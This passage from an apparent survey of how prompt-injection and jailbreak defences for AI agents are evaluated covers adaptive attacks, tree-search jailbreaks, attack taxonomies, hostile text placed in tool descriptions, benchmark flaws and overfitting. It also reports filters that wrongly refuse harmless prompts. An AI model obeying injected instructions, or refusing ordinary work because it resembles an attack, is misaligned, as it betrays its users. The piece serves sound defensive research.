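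The adaptive figures are also lower than a real attacker could achieve. Ma and colleagues made the program return a newly written injection even when an old one worked better, whereas a real attacker would use whichever worked. As a result, the adaptive ASR on GPT-4o-mini with no defence was 52.4%, below the fixed attack's 58.6%.

Success also depended on how much the user had left open. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks into three groups:

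- The user states the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one given in the request.
- The user states the action but leaves a detail to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file.
- The user leaves the action itself to outside content, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified everything, 31.1% when the user left a detail open and 54.2% when the user left the action open. If the user has told the agent to act on whatever it finds, a hostile request can pass as ordinary data, and a filter that looks for instructions has little to detect.

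The 54.2% comes from only 24 cases built on four user tasks, so its Clopper-Pearson interval is roughly 33% to 74%. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases overlap. On AgentDyn, which has 12 tasks of this kind, Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in two of the three settings. In the third, the agent read much the same outside content whatever the user specified. The finding is plausible but needs a larger sample. It matters for products because people use agents largely to avoid spelling out every step.

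### Old disguises and new attacks on current models

The best models now resist most well-known jailbreaks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. Each request was put through six fixed disguises, including encodings and role-play templates, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, agreed that the answer was harmful. By this standard, 80 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%).

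Franco also ran a tree search, in which an attacking model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the rest according to the target's replies. The search succeeded on 8.52% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5. These rates are about 50 and 140 times those of the fixed attempts, but the ratios are inflated because one search can include a few dozen queries and a fixed attempt is a single query. It is fairer to compare how many requests each method broke. The six disguises together broke at most 1.0% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, so the search broke at least eight times as many on Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many on Fable 5.

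Adapting to the target's replies may explain only part of that difference. About half of the successes recorded during the search on Fable 5 came at its first step, when it had little or no feedback. Franco later added Fable 5.1, a newer model, and found that a single persuasive rewrite of the request, with no feedback, succeeded 7.63% of the time, against 8.75% for the tree search. Writing a new attack for each request therefore worked nearly as well as searching on that model, but not on Fable 5, where the rewrite succeeded 0.42% of the time. In both cases, results from the fixed disguises were a poor guide to how often a new attack would succeed.

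All these rates are probably too low, because the five judges saw only answers that a first automated judge had flagged. On the other hand, Franco tested the models through their programming interface, and a finished product may have further safeguards.

### Are such powerful attackers realistic?

One objection to adaptive testing is that real attackers have limited time, money and access. Nasr and colleagues assume large computing resources to find out whether a defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. Athalye and colleagues go further and say that if finding an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, robustness has not increased. That is too strict for many practical purposes, because a defence is worth having if breaking it takes more time and money than the attacker would gain, even if someone with unlimited resources could break it. Nasr and colleagues accept that security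 can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but they point out that a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors is far below that level.

The objection would be stronger if the successful attacks had needed a long search. In the AgentDojo experiments where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. AutoDojo's attacker needed only six rounds, and doubling that to twelve raised the attack success rate against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%.

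The attacker's access is a more reasonable concern, because Nasr and colleagues gave the search access to the filters' confidence scores, which a deployed product would normally hide. But when Ma and colleagues supplied PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, the attack success rate fell to 23.4%, because the attacking model wrote injections aimed mainly at getting past the filter, and the agent then ignored them. This one experiment with one filter suggests that hiding the scores would not have protected PIGuard.

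Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can still be useful against careless attackers. A company that expects only careless attackers can reasonably test for only those, provided it states this in its threat model.

### Can anyone repeat the results?

Adaptive tests are harder to repeat than fixed ones. Ma and colleagues complain that the results of Nasr and colleagues depended partly on human attackers, which makes them neither reproducible nor scalable. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs tuning to its defence. If so, two teams could test the same defence and report very different success rates because one team was better at attacking. That is a serious drawback for ranking products. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most security evaluations of agents still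 use a fixed attack strategy, and this drawback may help explain why.

Partial automation has gone better than Tramèr and colleagues expected. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. In tests on 24 image defences, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than the leading standard tool on ten, and did about as well or better on the other 14. AutoDojo applies a similar approach to agents, but Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, so they cannot tell how much the results would vary.

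Poor repeatability also matters much less when an attack works, because anyone can rerun a successful attack even if nobody could repeat the search that led to it. Tramèr and colleagues released their code and contacted the designers of all 13 defences, and every team that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked. A failed attack is weaker evidence that a defence is secure, because more skilled or persistent attackers might have broken it.

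### When an adaptive attack fails

Testers can try only some of the attacks in *A*, so an untried attack may still work. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent reduced the average attack success rate on an open model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but an adaptive attacker could still use the ordinary attack, so the rate to report is at least 4.2%. Ma and colleagues reached a success rate of 7.7% with a different attack on a different model.

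The evaluation covered one defence, one fairly weak model and one family of adaptive attack. By its own account, the result bounds "*these* attacks, not all attacks", and two kinds are still to be tried: attacks that use the model's internal workings, and attacks that reach their goal using only tools the agent already has permission to use.

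## Do more attack prompts cover more kinds of attack?

A tester worried about untried attacks can easily use software to generate more prompts. A language model can reword one attack a thousand times, and a script can insert a thousand different goals into the same wording. But if a system resists the first version because it recognises the trick, it will probably resist most of the others for the same reason, so the tester learns little from each further failed attack.

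Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, whose answers tend to be alike. Suppose that a test has *n* prompts in clusters of *m*, and that each cluster holds variants of one attack. Let *r* be the correlation between results within a cluster, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the variants always succeed or fail together. Clustering multiplies the variance of the measured attack success rate (ASR) by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The test is therefore only as precise as one with

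*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent prompts, a number known as the effective sample size.

For example, 10,000 prompts in 20 clusters of 500, with *r* = 0.5, have an effective sample size of 10,000 / 250.5, or about 40 independent prompts. If all 10,000 fail, the upper limit on the true success rate is roughly 7%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent failures would give. Doubling the number of variants in each cluster would leave the effective sample size at about 40, while adding 20 new attacks with 500 variants each would raise it to about 80, though either way the total would be 20,000 prompts.

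A tester can't estimate *r* from a clean result, because *r* describes how successes cluster and a clean result has none. The tester would have to measure it on a weaker system. Like the zero-success bound, the effective sample size applies only to the kinds of attack the tester sampled.

### What the common benchmarks contain

Counting kinds of attack requires a list of them. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, proposed PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of what the attacker wants or how the text reaches the model. Each of its six classes covers one thing an attacker can change while making the same request: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason given for complying, the situation described, and the required form of the reply. The classes divide into 34 techniques and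 131 sub-techniques. One injection can belong to several classes.

The two researchers merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attacks and used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 8,663 templates. A template is the reusable wording around an attacker's request. The table shows results for four benchmarks that test agents (ASB, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn), for the broader benchmark CyberSecEval, and for the examples in a 2023 paper by Greshake and others. A class counts if at least 5% of the templates use it.

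| Source | Templates | Classes used, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 2 |
| CyberSecEval | 154 | 6 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 4 |
| Greshake and others | 20 | 6 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 4 |

ASB, the largest set, covers the fewest classes. Its 2,000 templates reuse the same 400 tool names, an average of five templates per name. Many evaluations of defences rely on the four agent benchmarks, each of which covers two to four classes and none of which has a template that changes the situation. A defence's score on one of these benchmarks is evidence about the classes that benchmark covers, not about prompt injection in general.

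Attackers who faced a live defence used a different mix of techniques from those in the benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. Attackers made the text harder for a filter to read in 69% of these templates, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates, and faked the source of the text in 76%, compared with 35%. However, this is a single contest, and its defences included filters, which give attackers a reason to disguise their text. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this contest and a similar one succeeded, so the percentages show what attackers tried rather than what worked.

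### Why a missing class matters

In a second paper, *AUTOPI* (2026), Damianakis and Psounis argue that a test with missing classes overstates robustness. Let *C* be the set of all classes and *S* the set that a test includes. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which the system withstands the best attacks from class *c*. The test can measure only the minimum over *S*, and

min over *c* in *S* of *R*(*c*) ≥ min over *c* in *C* of *R*(*c*).

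The two sides are equal only if the test includes the system's weakest class, or one equally weak. Suppose a system withstands attacks from five classes in at least 90% of scenarios, and attacks from the sixth in 40%. A test without the sixth class will give a figure of at least 90%, however many prompts it contains and however well its attacks adapt. The true figure may be below 40%, because an attacker can combine classes or use different ones in different scenarios.

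An adaptive attacker who can use any class of attack does not necessarily find the one the model resists least. Damianakis and Psounis quote results from Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could also have used that technique, so it must have neglected to explore it enough.

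### Breaking a system often or in many ways

AutoPI presents an attacking program of the same name. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques (the 131 in PIAtlas and one that the researchers added), then rewrites each failed injection up to three times with feedback from a judge. Including the one fixed attack it starts with, the program makes at most 529 attempts per scenario. It can also skip this sweep and use its attempts to rewrite the fixed attack.

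The researchers compared the two strategies on AgentDojo, against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, with 529 attempts per scenario. They measured technique coverage as the share of techniques with at least one successful injection. Rewriting the fixed attack succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios, and its successes used 20 of the 34 techniques. The sweep succeeded in 42.9% of scenarios but used 31 techniques. Of the successes from rewriting, 99% kept a technique from the fixed attack. All 20 techniques had appeared by the hundredth attempt, while new techniques continued to succeed in the sweep after that point.

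The 67.0% result is more useful for estimating how often a determined attacker would succeed, and a developer who published only the sweep's 42.9% would make the model look safer than it is. The sweep is more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix. The trade-off also depends on having a good starting attack. On a second benchmark, where the fixed attack broke none of the 41 scenarios, the sweep broke 14 and rewriting broke 12.

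Other strong attackers also rely on few techniques. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 84.1% of the AgentDojo scenarios with the same amount of compute as the sweep. In a longer run, its successes covered 21 techniques, but more than 99% of those successes used the same one.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Google, counts vulnerabilities instead of techniques. It defines a unique vulnerability as a distinct combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and an injection location, with at least one successful test. A thousand rewordings that cause the same harm by the same method from the same location therefore count once.

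ASPIRE has one component that looks for new vulnerabilities and another that confirms and extends promising ones. Against an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash in AgentDojo's environments, the exploring component alone found 81 unique vulnerabilities, with an attack success rate of 40.0%. The exploiting component alone had a higher success rate, 45.5%, but found only 24. Together they found 96, with a success rate of 52.4%.

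The choice of measure also changes which defence looks best. Damianakis and Psounis point to ASPIRE's results for three defences:

| Defence | ASR | Unique vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | – |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 7.3% |
| MELON | 51.0% | 18.8% |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 12.5% |

PIGuard lowers ASR the most of the three, while MELON barely lowers it. MELON is the best when measured by unique vulnerabilities, although none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

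Counts of unique vulnerabilities are hard to compare between testers, because ASPIRE draws up its own list of consequences and methods for each agent, and a list with finer categories would produce a higher count. ASPIRE also writes the user's harmless request, which it chooses to lead the agent to the injected text. Its success rates are not comparable with ordinary AgentDojo results because AgentDojo's requests are fixed.

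### Training on more attacks

Developers also use successful attacks as training data, so a repetitive collection could leave a model with gaps in its defences. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

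The team trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attacks that neither had been trained on. They took the highest of the three success rates as each copy's worst case. In that worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with supervised training, in which the model imitates recorded good behaviour. They also built a third attacker, part of a system called PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that its earlier successes do not explain. The worst cases were:

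| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But three of the four differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer amount to one or two of the 40 tasks, or 2.5 to 5 percentage points. On Llama, the two collections were also almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those results provide little evidence about the effect of size. The one large difference is 19 tasks against 11, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals, roughly 32% to 64% and 15% to 44%, overlap. As Zorz points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt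 injection* (2026), the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages describe known weak spots.

PIPETTE's attacker collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and its collection produced the strongest defence in every setup. More attacks can therefore accompany a better defence, provided they are varied. The PIPETTE paper's explanation is that PISmith and RL-Hammer kept reusing a few strategies. Both have features meant to encourage variety, but these are based on wording, and the RL-Hammer paper had reported that its attacker could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

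To check this explanation, the team measured how well the strategies in each collection accounted for a set of unseen attacks. The scores for PISmith and RL-Hammer stopped rising early in the search, while PIPETTE's kept rising to about 0.6 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, three times RL-Hammer's score. But a language model gave these scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgement. The collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled them. The team does not claim that low coverage is the only cause.

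Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from another group, which trained a model with additional attacks clustered on two templates. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Where the attack enters

PIAtlas leaves out how an injection reaches the model, but this can matter as much as its wording. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that the delivery method was decisive in many of them.

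Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They gave agents a tool under the attacker's control and put the same hostile text either in the tool's output, where benchmarks usually put it, or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. They ran 13 models through AgentDojo's four settings and changed only where the text appeared.

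GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks that arrived in tool output, so the zero-success bound puts the attack success rate at no more than 0.7%. When the same text arrived in the tool description, the success rate averaged 29.4% across the four settings. The same change in placement raised the rate from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the entry point changed from tool output to tool descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would change order, so knowing which of two models is safer against hostile tool output is little help in predicting which is safer against hostile tool descriptions.

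Most models had no large hidden weakness, though. Sakib and colleagues calculated how far each model's result for tool output fell below the worse of its two results. The mean was 9.1 percentage points but the median was only 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the total. A tester who checks only tool output will usually get a nearly correct estimate of a model's vulnerability, but will occasionally underestimate it by a lot.

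How well a defence works also depends on the entry point. On three models in the banking setting, repeating the user's request after the tool output cut the ASR through tool output from 18.1% to 10.4%. With the same defence, the ASR through tool descriptions was 54.6%, slightly above the 51.1% with no defence. A filter that withholds tools from the agent stopped every attack at both entry points, but it also cut clean utility from 64.6% to 27.1%.

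The study covers two entry points and one main attack text, but agents have other entry points, such as stored memory and uploaded files. An entry point matters only if an attacker can reach it under the threat model. For example, a company that writes all its own tool descriptions faces less risk from hostile descriptions than a company that installs tools from outside suppliers.

### Could coverage replace the attack count?

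Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks publish the techniques they use, and that evaluations give coverage and results for each class alongside the ASR from adaptive attacks. This would help readers see, for example, that an evaluation with 2,000 attacks tested only two of six classes. Rewording an attack can raise both the attack count and a measure of variety based on wording, but it doesn't increase coverage.

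Coverage can mean the share of techniques that a test tried or the share that worked, and the second is ambiguous as a measure of safety. AutoPI's sweep tried all 34 techniques against Claude Haiku 5.5, and nine worked, in 6 of 97 scenarios. A careless tester who tried only nine techniques on a much weaker model could report the same nine successes. To judge a system's robustness, readers need to know which techniques the tester tried as well as which ones worked.

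A technique that failed in a test may still work for a better attacker. Three techniques never succeeded in AutoPI's sweep of Qwen3.6-35B but succeeded for at least one rival program. The sweep stopped at the first success in each scenario, which may explain some of these differences.

Any coverage percentage also depends on the taxonomy used, and it can fall when researchers add techniques to the taxonomy, even if the test stays the same. Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh class. That is good evidence that PIAtlas covers what researchers have already described. It can't rule out new kinds of attack, though, and a test with 100% coverage could still miss an unknown technique because the percentage only counts techniques in the taxonomy.

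Including every known technique still leaves many combinations to try. The typical benchmark template combines three techniques, and 34 techniques can form 5,984 sets of three. AutoPI specifies only one sub-technique per injection.

The labels are another source of error. In the PIAtlas study, the first author labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's labels. Agreement between the two sets was 0.97 out of 1 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, but with only one human labeller, the study couldn't test whether other people would agree. In the AutoPI study, the labelling model's safety filter blocked 5.2% of requests, so the researchers left out some successful attacks. This removed 10% and 5% of two rival attackers' successes on AgentDojo, which may slightly favour AutoPI.

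AutoPI also has an advantage because it generates its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score them. To check this, the researchers measured the variety of the attacks without PIAtlas. AutoPI's sweep scored highest on the scenarios that the fixed attack had not broken, but over all scenarios the best rival matched it on one measure and beat it on another.

If coverage measures only which techniques were tried, a vendor could reach full coverage with 34 weak prompts, one per technique. A coverage figure therefore needs to come with the number of attempts and successes for each technique and entry point. By the zero-success bound, ruling out a 1% success rate for one technique takes 299 independent attempts, all of which fail. Doing so for all 34 techniques takes 10,166 attempts at one entry point and 20,332 across two.

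## What happens when defences are tuned to a benchmark?

Even a test that covers many kinds of attack can overstate a defence's robustness if the developers had access to the test while building the defence. Benchmark overfitting means doing well on a benchmark's particular attacks without resisting others. Developers can cause it by training a defence on the benchmark's attacks or close relatives of them, or by building many versions and keeping the one with the best score. A defence can also score well because of a flaw in the benchmark, such as attacks that are too easy to spot. Any of this can happen without anyone intending to mislead.

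### Keeping the best of many versions

Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a filter, all equally weak, with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 10%. The developer tests each version on 100 independent attacks and publishes the best result. A single version has a 5.76% chance of letting through five attacks or fewer, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0576)²⁰ ≈ 0.69.

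On average the best score is 4.8%, less than half the true rate, although no version is better than any other.

A confidence interval doesn't correct for picking the best version. The best version has a 38% chance of letting through four attacks or fewer. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 4 out of 100 runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, which excludes the true rate. A single version would get a result that low 2.4% of the time.

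Larger tests reduce the problem. With 10,000 independent attacks per version, the best score among 20 versions would average about 9.4%, though 10,000 rewordings of a few attacks would help much less. The effect is also smaller if every version faces the same attacks and the scores rise and fall together. The simplest fix is to test the chosen version once more on new attacks, where its expected ASR is 10% again.

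A documented case comes from chat rankings rather than security. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also found that when they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

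### Learning what attacks look like

A defence trained on known attacks may learn what those attacks look like instead of what makes them hostile. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, using only harmless text. They trained two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, with two methods for defending against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign.

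In the training data for such defences, the hostile instruction often comes late in the text. The team therefore put two ordinary exam questions into one prompt. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second questions. Without the defence, it refused 0.5% and 4%. The model's accuracy on the second question was 5% with StruQ and 62% without. The refusal rate rose from the first question to the second for both models, with both methods, on all three exams.

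The team also tested five filters that screen text before a model reads it, using 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. LakeraGuard wrongly blocked 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Protect AI's filter blocked 53.9%, compared with 13.8%. PromptGuard 2 did much better, at 11.5% and 7.4%. The suspicious words explain only part of these differences. When the team removed them, Protect AI's rate fell to 23.8%, but LakeraGuard's fell only to 47.7%.

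The evidence that defences also do worse on unfamiliar topics is weaker. StruQ cut Llama 3's average accuracy on the three exams from 31.6% to 12.8%, but the team had no familiar topics for comparison.

A filter that reacts to surface features should also miss attacks that lack them. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using a language model's internal activations on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin tested each dataset with a classifier trained without it. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four models. At the standard threshold, a classifier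 trained without HarmBench's prompts caught 42.8% of them.

Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could often get the right answer by recognising which dataset an example came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin disabled the shortcuts found in one classifier, the AUC barely changed, so these shortcuts may not be the main cause of the gap.

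*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The best filter on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. One of IBM's filters fell from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suspects that some filters were trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts were also written to be hard, with many harmful requests presented as business or research questions, so even a filter trained on neither set might have done worse on them.

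### Perfect scores on flawed tests

A defence can score almost perfectly on a benchmark without any training on its attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed two simple filters between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes unnecessary data from what the agent sends to a tool. The Sanitizer, a language model, rewrites what the tool returns, leaving out anything that looks like an injected instruction.

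With GPT-4o and the same prompt on every benchmark, the Sanitizer cut the ASR from 57.7% to zero on AgentDojo and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent. It also stopped every attack that the team added to τ-bench, a test of conversational agents. On AgentDojo, clean utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. The Minimizer alone left an ASR of 18.2%, and adding it to the Sanitizer only lowered utility further. On the fourth benchmark, ASB, the Sanitizer's ASR was 16.3%, although the team claims "perfect security" on all four. The team attributes the remaining successful attacks to attack tools that do nothing visibly harmful.

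Weak attacks explain much of the defences' success. Many of the benchmarks' injections have telltale formatting that a language model easily recognises. In AgentDojo's workplace chat setting, the team tried the standard attack, then injections disguised as trustworthy information, and then a program that used knowledge of the defence to refine its attacks over ten rounds. The attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from zero to 12.5% and then to 30.0%.

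Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found errors in the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo cases, the injection overwrites data that the task needs, such as the amount on a bill the user wants to pay. No agent can complete the task without that data, so a filter that deletes the whole bill scores no worse than one that removes only the hostile text. Another task counts as failed if the right person gets the right message and also an extra one. After the team corrected such problems, GPT-4o without a defence completed 72.2% of its tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

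ASB adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection, whether or not the agent chose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. ASB also gives a perfect utility score to any agent that calls every available tool, and InjecAgent doesn't measure utility. They recommend no longer using either benchmark for security evaluations.

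### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that older benchmarks also hide the damage defences do to ordinary work. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads, and the material it reads rarely contains legitimate instructions. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan or making it ignore every instruction it finds. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in.

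Both teams tested several of the same defences on GPT-4o with AgentDojo's standard attack. The AgentDojo figures are those that Bhagwatkar and colleagues report (for CaMeL, they repeat its designers' results), and the AgentDyn figures are from Li, Wen and colleagues:

| Defence | AgentDojo clean utility | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn clean utility | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
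| Prompt Sandwiching | 85.5% | 27.8% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 41.7% | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Protect AI | 41.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | 73.1% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Tool Filter, which selects the tools for a task in advance, looks like a good compromise on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it withheld tools that the agent later needed. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything, so it could not complete any task that required a new plan. Protect AI's filter misclassified helpful instructions as attacks.

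DRIFT, which also plans ahead but can approve later changes, kept clean utility at 30.0% with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.8%. Meta-SecAlign, which runs on a different model, had the best balance, with 55.0% clean utility and a 9.0% ASR, but adaptive search had already broken it on AgentDojo.

These results probably overstate the drawbacks of planning ahead. AgentDyn consists entirely of tasks chosen to require replanning, and nobody has measured how common such tasks are in real use. The team also instructed the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, though a real product could ask when its plan needs to change. Hao Li, the first author, also led the work on PIGuard and DRIFT, so rivalry does not explain the poor results.

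AgentDyn is less useful as a test of security. It uses one stock attack. The team focused on older models because newer ones, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, were probably trained on that attack. This could explain why the attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini.

### Which remedies work?

Developers can hold out whole families of attack while they build a defence and test on them only at the end. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) keeps 21 evaluation scenarios separate from 10 development scenarios. A random split is not enough, because variants of one attack end up on both sides. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others, and recommends testing across several. But the held-out families are still known attacks, and Fomin warns that a good result on them is not evidence of resistance to adaptive attackers. A developer who checks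 the held-out score after every change is also selecting on it, as in the example of the 20 filters.

Private test sets make it harder to train on the attacks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark secret partly for this reason. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes another benchmark, which its organisers plan to keep private and refresh through new competitions.

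But secrecy is hard to maintain. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that evaluators who test a model through its owner's interface reveal their prompts to the owner. It proposes sending the model and the prompts, both encrypted, into a sealed hardware environment. Some organisers also share attacks deliberately. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Gray Swan withheld most of the 2,679 attacks in one benchmark from the public but gave participating laboratories the full attack data on their own models. This helps the laboratories fix weaknesses, but if they train on the data, their later scores on that benchmark will be inflated.

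Even if a test were kept perfectly secret, a developer could submit 20 equally weak filters, publish only the best score and gain as much as on a public test. Singh and colleagues therefore want leaderboards to publish every score and limit how many private versions each developer can test, for example to three at a time. Outsiders also can't check a secret test for flaws like those in AgentDojo and ASB unless the organisers admit independent auditors.

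Generating new attacks for each defence, as AutoDojo does, leaves developers no fixed set of attacks to tune against, but the result then depends on the generator. With the same budget against DataFilter, the best of four earlier adaptive attackers succeeded in 5.7% of cases and AutoDojo in 33.4%. A developer who tuned DataFilter against the earlier attackers might have thought it needed little more work. Ma and colleagues also released a library of attacks generated by AutoDojo, and testers who reuse it are using a static benchmark again. Developers can also train defences on generated attacks, and PIPETTE's results suggest that this works better when the attacks are varied.

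Reporting clean utility beside the ASR reveals overblocking only if the ordinary tasks include the kind of text that the defence wrongly blocks. Testers should also report utility under attack. On AgentDyn, a GPT-4o agent with PromptGuard 2 completed 60.0% of its tasks without an attack but only 20.8% under attack, because the filter discards the whole tool output when it detects an injection. An attacker could exploit this to stop the agent from working.

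Chat models can have a similar problem. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that three of eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests without a disguise. These models may be robust, they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, or the judge may have made errors. A tester could check whether the models react only to the disguise by putting the same disguises around harmless requests and counting the refusals.

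## Can robustness be measured by the effort an attack takes?

Secret test sets and freshly generated attacks make an attack success rate (ASR) harder to inflate, but the rate still doesn't measure how much effort each success took. Older branches of security use the work factor, which is the expected effort of the easiest attack that succeeds. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for language models.

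Encryption is the clearest case. If the best attack on a 128-bit key is to guess it, an attacker needs about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average. An attacker could break the key in principle, but nobody has enough computing power to make that many guesses.

For an AI system, let *A* be the set of attacks that the threat model allows. Suppose that each try of attack *a* costs *c*(*a*) and succeeds with probability *p*(*a*), independently of earlier tries. The attacker then needs 1/*p*(*a*) tries on average, so

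work factor = min over *a* in *A* of *c*(*a*) / *p*(*a*).

For example, one attack might cost a cent per try and work once in 1,000 tries, while another costs $50 and always works. Their ASRs are 0.1% and 100%, but the first costs only $10 per success on average, so the work factor is $10. A developer who blocked only the attack with the 100% ASR would leave the work factor unchanged.

### What a single success rate hides

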